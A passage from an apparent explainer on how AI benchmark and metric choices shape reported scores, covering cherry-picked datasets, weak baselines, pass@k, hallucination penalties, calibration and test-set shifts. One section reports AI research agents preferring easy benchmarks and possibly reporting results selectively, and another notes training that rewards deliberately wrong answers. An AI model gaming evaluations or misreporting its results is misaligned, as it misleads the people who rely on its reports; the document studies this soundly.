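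Reporting more datasets helps only if it leaves fewer to omit. Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, worked out what happens when a new algorithm is no better than the old one. They treat the measured improvement on each of $N$ datasets as an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a researcher may report just one dataset, the probability of finding a "significant" improvement at level $\alpha$ is

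$$1-(1-\alpha)^{N},$$

which is 64% for 20 datasets and the usual 5% level.

Suppose the researcher must report $n$ datasets instead. Under the standard test, their average improvement is significant if it exceeds $1.645/\sqrt{n}$, a threshold that falls as $n$ grows. If the researcher reports the best 20 of 40 datasets, the threshold is 0.37 and the average improvement is nearly 0.8, although the algorithm has improved nothing. Six datasets were safer than three in the forecasting study because the pool stayed at 13. If the pool grows along with the number reported, reporting more datasets doesn't protect against this selection. By choosing among 66 real datasets, Komiyama and Maehara could also make logistic regression look better than gradient-boosted trees, a more powerful method that won on most of the 66.

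The choice of benchmarks matters less when some systems are clearly better than others. Dehghani and colleagues recomputed the rankings of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a successor to GLUE, for every subset of its eight tasks. Only six models came first in any of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. The top three places varied more, with almost 60 different orderings. On another suite, the Long Range Arena, they list four cases of dropping a single task, and the winner changed in two of them.

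Many current leaderboards have a similar problem. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten of them, covering language, images, audio, tables and time series. For each pair among the top 20 models, Oh checked whether the leader's margin was large compared with its variation from task to task, and whether the leader won more than 60% of the tasks. A further check used the breakdown point, the smallest share of the $k$ tasks whose removal costs model A its lead over model B:

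$$BP(A,B)=\frac{1}{k}\,\min\{|S| : \text{A no longer leads B once the tasks in } S \text{ are removed}\}$$

In the contract table, dropping the licences benchmark, one of the four, puts C ahead of B, so B's lead has a breakdown point of 25%. Oh counts a lead as fragile if its breakdown point is 20% or less, which is possible only in a suite of at least five tasks.

More than half of the comparisons failed at least one check, which was enough to count as fragile. That standard is easy to meet, but on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, the failure rate stayed above 30% when Oh relaxed any single threshold. Failures were most common among the ten best models. They were about as common with all 57 subjects as with seven, so adding similar tasks doesn't by itself make a lead more secure.

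### Benchmark choice by AI research agents

Software agents that plan, run and write up research projects now also choose benchmarks. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether two such systems tend to choose easy ones. They invented a task for the test, because a system might pick a real benchmark for being well known. In the task, a program had to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes.

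The researchers built 20 datasets in five tiers of difficulty, gave them random five-letter names, and shuffled the list for every run. Each system had to pick four datasets. The researchers ran each system 1,000 times with the best previous score for each dataset, which was higher for easier datasets, and 1,000 times without those scores.

The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest tier when the scores were visible and 18.0% when they were not, close to the 20% expected by chance. These figures come from the roughly one-third of runs in which it named its datasets. The other system, Agent Laboratory, ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. This does no harm on a shuffled list, but a list sorted by popularity or score would bias the selection.

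Both systems chose their benchmarks before running their own methods. The AI Scientist v2's preference therefore raises the absolute score readers see, but doesn't necessarily help a new method beat its rivals. Because reliability claims depend on the absolute score, this is still a problem for them.

Evidence from newer agents is thin and mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), 7 of 11 people expected an agent to cherry-pick its results or otherwise make them look better. In the two projects studied, the agents instead started with marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), on misreporting by research agents, mentions two 2026 case studies that point to selective reporting.

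### Weak baselines

A developer can also make a system look good by choosing weak competitors or by testing strong ones badly. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) point out that the people presenting a new model typically pick its competitors and usually re-score them. A's maker could leave B out of the contract comparison, or test B with a badly worded prompt.

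The competitor can even be an earlier version of the same model. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers claiming that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its answers, improved language models' reasoning. Most of the papers reported a score for the model before reinforcement learning that was well below its score in official releases or standardized evaluations. In quite a few, the model scored lower after reinforcement learning than it had before when evaluated correctly.

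The likely causes are a poor prompt, too little room for the untrained model to finish its answer, or a scoring program that failed to recognise correct answers in an unexpected format. Training can then raise the score just by teaching the model to follow the format, but a better prompt would have had the same effect without training.

One of the seven papers reported that training a model with even random rewards raised its accuracy by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The paper gave the model's accuracy before training as about 49%, but other evaluations found it was near 64%. The gain would be only about 6 points if measured from the higher figure. The true gain could be larger, because a better test set-up might have raised the trained model's score too. Finding out would require rerunning both models under the same settings. Chandak and colleagues ask that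 future papers release the trained models and their individual answers, which would make such checks much easier.

This also happens outside language models. A 2024 review by McGreivy and Hakim, cited by Stoltz and colleagues, covered 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations of physics and engineering faster than standard numerical methods. Sixty of the papers under-reported how well the standard methods performed.

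### Small suites chosen by a rule

Running every benchmark is expensive, and a small suite can give nearly the same ranking if nobody picks it to suit a particular system. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, tested rules that look only at features of the datasets, such as their size or the shape of their time series, and never at the results of the models being compared. One of the best, called farthest-first, starts with the dataset that is least like the average. It then keeps adding the dataset that is farthest from everything already in the suite $S$:

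$$j^*=\arg\max_{j\notin S}\;\min_{i\in S}\; d(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of features of dataset $i$, and $d$ is the distance between two such lists.

In a test with 112 time-series datasets and 35 methods, the best selection rule picked five datasets whose ranking of the methods had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from all 112, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Averaged over suites of two to 20 datasets, the correlation was about 0.95 for the best rule and 0.92 for random choice. The rules also beat random choice on 57 language tasks, but they gave little or no improvement on 30 recommender-system datasets, probably because the available features are poor predictors of which models will do well. Most of the protection against bias comes from choosing datasets without regard to the results, and using a rule instead of random choice adds a little accuracy.

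A subset of benchmarks can closely reproduce the full ranking of systems and still get the top system wrong. Gusev and Zaytsev also report mean reciprocal rank, which normally measures how near the top the correct item lands. On the language tasks, it averaged about 0.44 for one version of farthest-first selection and 0.64 for random subsets, even though farthest-first preserved the overall order better.

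Choosing tasks at random can also mislead, because any one draw can be unlucky. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that random subsets of tasks ranked agents fairly well on average, but in the worst case the correlation with the full ranking was −0.19. With a fixed rule of using tasks of medium difficulty, the correlation never fell below 0.56, and it stayed above 0.87 wherever there were enough such tasks.

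Evaluators can also use the scores of earlier models to choose tests for new ones. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, looks for a few benchmarks that together predict all the others, by maximizing

$$F(S)=\sum_{j}\max_{i\in S} r^+_{ij},$$

where $r^+_{ij}$ is the correlation between the scores on benchmarks $i$ and $j$, with negative values set to zero. Each benchmark thus counts for as much as its best stand-in within the suite. Five of MMLU's 57 subjects, chosen this way, explained 92% of the variation in models' scores on the rest, compared with 89% for five random subjects. The method held up fairly well on models released after the selection. On a table of scores that developers had chosen to report, two-thirds of it blank, no rule did significantly better than random choice, and none predicted the missing scores well.

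A suite that is too small can't reliably rank models with similar scores. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) tested methods for selecting questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. With only ten questions, none of the methods could reliably rank two models unless their accuracy differed by almost 15 points. Adding benchmarks can help even when the existing ones are well chosen. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) expanded a curated suite of ten benchmarks to a pool of 148, using developers' own, very incomplete reports. The correlation between the suite's model rankings and those on held-out benchmarks rose from 0.80 to 0.84.

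Averaging all available benchmarks can also bias the ranking, because near-duplicates get more total weight as more of them are added. If someone published a second shipping benchmark with the same results as the first, C would overtake B in the contract table. Lin and Lin reduce this effect by giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions. When they added copies of existing benchmarks, models moved by an average of 0.63 places under their method and 1.95 under equal weighting.

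As with ImageNet, a suite that ranks systems correctly may still give the wrong error rate. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) changed the mix of questions in a language-model test and found that a typical model's accuracy varied by 3.4 percentage points in English and 5.0 in Korean, even where the models' overall ranking stayed the same. For the contract assistant, a 3.4-point drop in accuracy would mean 57 errors in 500 clauses instead of 40.

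## How does the choice of metric change what a score says?

The same model's answers to the same test cases can produce different scores, depending on how the developer turns them into a number. Suppose the contract assistant labels every clause five times, because its output varies a little from run to run, and each label has a 92% chance of being right. If the runs were independent, all five labels for a clause would be right with probability $0.92^5$, or 66%, and at least one would be right with probability $1-0.08^5$, or almost 100%. The developer could truthfully report any of these three figures.

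### At least once or every time

Engineers call the share of cases with at least one success in $k$ runs pass@k, and the share with $k$ successes pass^k. If $p_t$ is the chance of success on case $t$, their expected values over $T$ cases are

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac1T\sum_{t}\big[1-(1-p_t)^k\big],\qquad \text{pass}^k=\frac1T\sum_{t}p_t^{\,k}.$$

The 66% figure holds only if every clause has the same 92% chance of a correct answer. All five runs on a clause use the same text, model and instructions, so whatever caused one error will probably cause another. At its rates of 97% on easy clauses and 72% on hard ones, the assistant would get 73% of clauses right in all five runs. At the extreme, it could get the same 460 clauses right and the same 40 wrong in every run, and all three metrics would equal 92%. Distinguishing these cases requires running each clause more than once.

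Pass@k suits tasks where someone can easily recognise a right answer, for example by running a program's tests. It makes no sense for a label with two possible values, because tossing a coin five times for each clause would give at least one right label for 97% of clauses.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton examined whether AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases, had become more reliable as they became more accurate. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each agent five times on each task. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they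 were in their results.

From these runs they calculated twelve metrics of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. One of them, outcome consistency, is

$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac1T\sum_{t}(2\hat p_t-1)^2,$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the observed success rate on task $t$. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task. It was low for all 15 models. Most agents coped well with failing tools, but several lost accuracy when the team merely rephrased the request. An overall score, the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench over 24 months of releases and hardly at all on GAIA.

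This metric isn't quite independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics that way. An agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent, while an agent with 92% accuracy can't score below $(2\times0.92-1)^2$, or 0.71. This may partly explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The general finding doesn't rest on this metric alone, but the size of the improvement depends on giving the three groups equal weight, since calibration improved noticeably and consistency didn't.

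They deliberately left safety out of the average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review that adopts their four groups, adds recoverability and governability for agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory.

### The average or the worst group

A lawyer who sees only hard clauses will get 72% accuracy from the assistant, whatever its average. Worst-group accuracy is $\min_g A_g$, where $A_g$ is the accuracy on group $g$.

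An average can hide large differences between categories, even in the accuracy of the benchmark itself. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites an audit of MMLU that found errors in 6.49% of questions on average but in 57% of those on virology, although the virology sample was small. *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a test of social bias in Bangla and English, found that all four models it covered leaned towards stereotypes, but in different categories, so two models with similar averages could be biased against different groups. In *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 factual questions from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, the leading models in the six subject areas came from three different laboratories, so a law firm that picks the overall leader may not get the model that knows the most law.

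The worst group's score tends to be too low because the group is picked for scoring lowest, which is the winner's curse in reverse. Suppose an evaluator splits the 500 clauses into ten groups of 50, and the assistant's true accuracy is 92% in every group. The lowest group score will still average about 86%, by chance alone. Only 16% of the benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* used statistical tests in their comparisons, so readers often can't tell a weak group from an unlucky one. Averages also depend on how they are weighted, for example whether every question or every benchmark counts equally.

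### Accuracy and guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring is a main reason language models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average and an abstention earns none, so guessing scores higher on average unless $p$ is zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine scored answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but its grading guide might still rank "I don't know" below an answer containing falsehoods.

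In their account, the errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain on those birthdays, but developers choose between models by accuracy, and abstaining lowers accuracy.

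OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article on the same research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini scores two percentage points higher on accuracy but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Deducting a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order.

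The error rate here depends on which questions are counted. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% of all questions incorrectly, which is 54% of the questions it answered and 33% of those it didn't get right. A lawyer who has an answer from the model needs the 54% figure, because it leaves out the questions the model didn't answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a stated confidence threshold. Answering then beats abstaining when

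$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>t.$$

At $t=0.5$ a wrong answer loses one point, and at $t=0.9$ it loses nine. Stating the penalty lets a model guess when told to guess and abstain when told to be careful, so a developer doesn't have to give up accuracy to get caution.

A later paper by the same group, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested the incentive on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This technique reduced wrong answers for every model, but it also reduced right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

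The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but not how many developers have turned down such techniques because of a leaderboard. That part of the argument is plausible but unmeasured. Stating a threshold helps only if models can follow it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt to train this ability failed to produce different behaviour at different thresholds, and proposes a new training method.

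AA-Omniscience already uses a penalty. Its index, for $c$ right answers, $p$ partly right, $i$ wrong and $a$ abstentions, is

$$\text{OI}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy in the original results, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest on the index, at 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. The published rates imply that GPT-5 answered about 49% of all questions incorrectly and Claude about 31%. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth.

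The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", $i/(p+i+a)$, the share of wrong answers among questions the model didn't get fully right. It falls to zero for a model that never answers. In one 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, GPT-6 Astra led on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 on accuracy, with 67%. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined most questions, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. On a later version of the test, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate, with 79%, and Gemini 4 Carbon as having the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. A company could use any of these measures to call its model the most reliable.

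### Calibration or ranking

If a system reports its confidence, evaluators can check whether that confidence matches its accuracy (calibration) or whether the system is more confident when right than when wrong (discrimination). Rabanser and colleagues measured discrimination with AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure.

A model can be well calibrated but bad at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, or the reverse. An assistant that gave 60% confidence for every right label and 55% for every wrong one would be badly calibrated, yet a lawyer who learned the pattern could catch every error. An assistant that always gave 92% could be calibrated on average but 20 points overconfident on hard clauses and 5 points underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered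 study of 11 models, found a similar pattern. The models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest.

Newer agents in the Princeton study, especially Anthropic's, were generally better calibrated, meaning they estimated more accurately how often they succeed overall. On GAIA, their discrimination, or ability to tell which tasks they would fail, had not noticeably improved, and for some of the latest models it had got worse. On τ-bench, discrimination mostly improved, but from such a low level that for most models, keeping only the confident answers was no better than keeping a random selection.

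The answer key affects these results too. Another group had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and the Princeton team removed those tasks. Calibration then looked much better, because an agent that confidently gives a right answer appears overconfident if the key is wrong.

Calibration is also a poor target by itself. A model that answered everything wrongly and reported 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that, in practice, some ways of combining rewards for accuracy and calibration can encourage a model to answer wrongly so that its accuracy matches its confidence. The Brier score, the average of $(c_i-y_i)^2$ for confidence $c_i$ and outcome $y_i$ (1 for success, 0 for failure), reflects both calibration and discrimination, but a poor score doesn't show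 which of the two is at fault.

### A bias test that partly measures reasoning

A metric can also measure something other than what its name suggests. BBQ is a widely used test of social bias made up of short passages and multiple-choice questions. In one example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't contain enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may have failed to notice that the information is missing.

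In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. They excluded eight benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together or the answer format caused problems. BBQ's accuracy score ranked models more as reasoning benchmarks did than as other bias tests did, which is not what would be expected if it measured bias. The average strength of its correlation was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with bias tests (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

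That is good evidence that BBQ accuracy partly measures how well a model reasons about what information a passage does and doesn't contain. It is weaker evidence that the test misses bias, because the other bias benchmarks often disagreed with each other and so gave BBQ no firm standard to match. The analysis also didn't control for the general ability that raises a model's scores on most tests.

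BBQ has a second metric, a bias score, which depends on the direction of the errors. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 such questions correctly. One picks the stereotyped person in all 20 of its errors, and the other does so in only 10. Their accuracy is identical, but only the first shows a bias. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy is reported more often than the bias score, and is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. Most versions of the test also ask a model each question only once. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), which adapts the test to Filipino, averages 50 runs because the answers vary between runs.

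The scoring method also had a large effect. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, and found that two benchmarks ranked models more similarly if both used a language model as the judge. Once they accounted for this, sharing a subject no longer made two benchmarks' rankings more similar.

### When is a choice of metric legitimate?

A choice of metric is legitimate if it follows from what errors cost in use, and it is selection if it follows from the results. The costs given earlier for the contract assistant were \$20 for a lawyer to read a clause and \$200 for a missed error. Accepting a label with probability $p$ of being right costs $(1-p)\times\$200$ on average, which is less than \$20 when $p$ is above 90%. In general, if checking costs $c$ and a missed error costs $L$, the threshold is

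$$t=1-\frac{c}{L}.$$

Here $t$ is 0.9, so the penalty for a wrong label is nine points. The assistant scores 460 − 9 × 40 = 100 points by labelling all 500 clauses. A version that abstained on the hard clauses would score 388 − 9 × 12 = 280, although its accuracy would drop from 92% to 77.6%. Each point is worth \$20 saved, so the 180-point gap equals the \$3,600 that the firm saved earlier by having a lawyer read the hard clauses.

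If a missed error costs another firm \$2,000, that firm would need a threshold of 99% and should have a lawyer read even the easy clauses. No single penalty suits both firms. The one-point penalty in AA-Omniscience is right for a user who wants an answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. That may be fine for trivia, but it is far too lenient for liability caps.

The choice between the other metrics also depends on how the agent will be used. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. An airline that lets an agent grant refunds should require it to succeed every time, because two customers with the same claim ought to get the same answer.

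The developer of the contract assistant could choose from at least these figures, all from the same model and the same kinds of clause:

| Metric | Result |
|---|---|
| Right at least once in five runs | 99.97% |
| Right in a single run | 92% |
| Right in all five runs | 73% |
| Right in a single run, hard clauses | 72% |
| Right in all five runs, hard clauses | 19% |

One way to detect selection is to ask whether the developer would have reported the same metric if the results had been different. Outsiders can rarely tell, but a developer can make the answer clear by naming the metric and the harms it is meant to reflect before running the test. OpenAI's argument for penalising errors favours its newer model over its older one, but it would be just as good if the order were reversed, because it rests on the harm done by wrong answers. Readers can't assume that a company's choice of metric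 is independent of its results if it switches from accuracy to hallucination rate in the year its accuracy falls behind.

Costs are often uncertain, and a developer who has seen the results can pick a convenient estimate within a reasonable range. Publishing the counts of right, wrong and unanswered cases for each group and each run removes most of that freedom, because buyers can then apply their own costs.

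## What happens when the test cases differ from the cases met in use?

A buyer who knows the contract assistant's accuracy on each kind of clause can work out its accuracy on a different mix of clauses. The assistant labels 97% of easy clauses correctly and 72% of hard ones. If a share $h$ of the clauses are hard, its accuracy is

$$A(h)=0.97\,(1-h)+0.72\,h=0.97-0.25\,h.$$

A fifth of the test clauses were hard, which gives the advertised accuracy of 92%. At a law firm that negotiates unusual deals, half the clauses might be hard, and accuracy would fall to 84.5%. The same assistant would then make about 78 errors in 500 clauses instead of 40.

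The higher error rate reverses the decision to rely on the AI. At the earlier costs of \$20 to read a clause and \$200 for a missed error, the expected loss from an unread clause is now \$31 instead of \$16, which is more than the cost of reading it. A firm that believes the advertisement reads nothing and loses \$15,500 on average over 500 clauses. Reading every clause would cost \$10,000, and reading only the hard half would cost \$6,500, including expected losses from the unread half.

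The share of hard clauses can also change which product is best. A rival that gets 90% of clauses right, whether hard or not, scores two points below the assistant on the developer's test and 5.5 points above it at this firm. The two score the same when 28% of the clauses are hard.

All this assumes that the 97% and 72% rates hold at the new firm. They may not, because a hard clause in a shipping contract could be harder than one in a software licence. Reweighting the results to match the firm's own mix corrects for the share of clauses in each group, but not for differences within a group.

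### Rare cases and false alarms

The mix matters even more when a system searches for something rare. Suppose another version of the assistant flags dangerous clauses. It flags 90% of the dangerous ones (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the harmless ones alone (its specificity). If a share $\pi$ of all clauses are dangerous, the chance that a flagged clause really is dangerous, called the positive predictive value, is

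$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}.$$

Developers often balance a test so that it contains enough rare cases. If an assistant flags 90% of dangerous clauses and 10% of harmless ones, 90% of its flags are right on a test where half the clauses are dangerous. At a firm where only 2% are dangerous, 1,000 clauses include 20 dangerous ones, of which the assistant flags 18, and 980 harmless ones, of which it flags 98. Only 18 of those 116 flags, or about 16%, are right.

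Accuracy is 90% both on the balanced test and at this firm, so a lawyer who sees only that figure won't know that most flags at the firm will be false alarms. An assistant that flagged nothing would be 98% accurate there. Unflagged clauses are less risky at the firm than on the test, since only two of the 884 are dangerous, compared with one in ten on the test.

*Transforming sepsis management* (2025), a review of AI for detecting sepsis, lists balancing, prevalence and case definition among the dataset features that strongly influence reported performance.

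### Convenience samples and reused exams

People who build tests often start with the cases they can easily get. *Measuring what Matters* counted how often this happens in language-model benchmarks. The team searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model screened out most of those, then 29 expert reviewers examined the remaining 522 and kept 445.

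Of the 445 benchmarks, 12.3% took all their questions from data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% took some of their questions from such data, for a total of 39%. (The 27% that *EvalSafetyGap* cites leaves out the first group.) Only 17.1% drew any questions at random from a defined set of possible tasks. Many reused existing material, with 42.6% taking data from earlier benchmarks and 38.2% using human exams or other existing sources.

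Questions that are easy to collect aren't necessarily easy to answer, and the review didn't measure how much these choices affected scores. But it gives an example of how they could. AIME, an American mathematics competition that many benchmarks borrow from, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score is therefore little guide to how well it handles large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

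Exams can also mislead because they test only part of a job. Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), a press release on the review, gives the example of a model that does well on multiple-choice medical questions and gains a reputation for doctor-level expertise. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

The review has its own selection problem because it covers conference papers and so misses many tests that companies build and publish themselves. Agreement between reviewers was also only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The percentages are a reasonable guide to academic benchmarks but a weaker guide to the tests in a company's launch announcement.

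### Ambiguous and faulty questions

Removing cases with doubtful labels can also change a test's mix of cases. Suppose two lawyers labelled every clause independently and disagreed on 40 of the 100 hard ones. The assistant matched the final answer key on 24 of those 40 and on 48 of the other 60. If the developer drops the 40 disputed clauses, accuracy rises to 436 out of 460, or 94.8%, but the lawyers who buy the assistant will still have clauses like these in their contracts.

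Yet some questions do deserve to go. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and scoring errors in nine benchmarks. They started from the common practice of summing up a model by its average score. That makes sense if a single ability drives all the results, in which case the chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly follows what is known as the Rasch model:

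$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-z_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $z_j$ is the question's difficulty. A more able model then has a better chance of answering each question correctly, so models that get one question right should also tend to get the others right. If strong models tend to miss a question that weak ones get right, the question may be flawed.

The team ranked the questions in each benchmark by how badly they broke this pattern, and experts checked the 50 most suspicious. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the 50 were faulty. The faults were varied:

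- One question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, asked for the cost of some popsicles and ice cream bars. The scoring program accepted "\$7" and rejected "\$7.00".
- A scanning error in a Thai exam turned the numeral seven into a three, which removed the right answer from the options.
- A safety test asked in slang for a character who was a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds did better, because they avoided the stereotype by accident.

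Such faults can change a ranking. DeepSeek-R1 was third from bottom on GSM8K before a revision of the benchmark and second from top afterwards.

The share of faulty questions in GSM8K depends on what counts as a fault. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier revision for a figure of about 5%, but the labels they took from that revision for their own experiment mark 88 of 997 questions, nearly 9%, as invalid. When they checked the first 100 questions and included scoring errors, about 30 were faulty, almost all because the scoring program had marked correct answers wrong. Stanford News' *Researchers work to squash ‘fantastic bugs’ hidden in AI benchmarks* misreads the 5% figure for GSM8K's questions and reports that one in twenty benchmarks is invalid.

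If a benchmark draws on several abilities, the method can also flag a good question that breaks the pattern because it tests something the others don't. A developer who deleted every flagged question automatically could remove the cases that made the test broad. Truong and colleagues use the statistics only to decide which questions experts should read first, which avoids most of this risk.

### How a copy of ImageNet became harder

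The effect of cleaning is easiest to see in ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. Its creators collected candidate images from websites such as Flickr and showed each one to several paid workers, who picked out the images that matched a label such as "goldfish" or "throne". An image got into the test only if a convincing majority selected it. Images with a high selection frequency, meaning the share of workers who select them, are generally easy to recognise.

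In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated ImageNet's original process to build a new test set of 10,000 images, using the same source, similar upload dates and the same instructions to workers. Every model did worse on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. A new test set built in a similar way for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of much smaller images, lowered scores by 3 to 15 points.

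They split the difference between the old error rate $L_S$ and the new one $L_{S'}$ into three parts:

$$L_S-L_{S'}=\underbrace{(L_S-L_{\mathcal D})}_{\text{fit to the old test}}+\underbrace{(L_{\mathcal D}-L_{\mathcal D'})}_{\text{different images}}+\underbrace{(L_{\mathcal D'}-L_{S'})}_{\text{luck in the new sample}}$$

$L_{\mathcal D}$ and $L_{\mathcal D'}$ are the error rates on the two populations from which the old and new test images came. With 10,000 images, luck explains about one point either way. If researchers had fitted their models too closely to the old test, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. In fact, better models lost slightly less. The new accuracy was close to

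$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}}=1.11\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{old}}-20.2,$$

so a model that scored 60% on the old test lost 13.6 points, and one that scored 80% lost 11.4. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images must be slightly harder. When they used only the easiest candidates, the old scores returned almost exactly.

The fall in accuracy was puzzling because the researchers had deliberately matched the new images to the old ones on selection frequency. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the fall to the matching itself. Only about ten workers had rated each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy. Most Flickr candidates for the new set are poor matches for their label, so when one gets a high rating, it is fairly likely to be due to chance. An ImageNet photo with the same rating is more likely to be a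 good match because it has already passed one round of selection.

They compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times, a few of the fair ones will land heads all ten times. Those few then have the same record as the rigged coins, but flipping them again would expose the difference.

In a simplified model, the selection frequencies of Flickr and ImageNet images follow Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$ and Beta$(\alpha+1,\beta)$ distributions. With $n$ workers per image, the new test then has the distribution

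$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;p_{\text{ImageNet}}+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;p_{\text{Flickr}}.$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 2, ten workers produce a test that is about 71% like ImageNet and 29% like unfiltered Flickr. Forty workers would raise the ImageNet share to 91%, but no finite number of workers would remove the bias entirely.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers look at each image. In the original measurements, the new images had a higher average selection frequency than the old ones (73% against 71%). In the repeat, the new images had a lower one (80.7% against 85.2%). After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of an 11.7-point fall remained unexplained.

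This is the winner's curse again, with photos in place of model variants. A contract-review company could run into it by building a "matched" test from clauses that a couple of lawyers had rated for difficulty. The 83% and 72% figures each describe the model's accuracy on photographs that a certain share of workers found recognisable. Pictures from a user's phone haven't been filtered that way, so neither figure is the model's accuracy on photographs in general.

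### Labels that exist only where somebody acted

Sometimes even the people running the test cannot tell that cases are missing. Suppose the firm with 1,000 clauses reads only the 116 that the assistant flags. It finds 18 dangerous clauses and never learns about the other two. The assistant has caught every dangerous clause in the firm's records, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. The records would look the same if the unread clauses included 50 dangerous ones and the true sensitivity were 26%.

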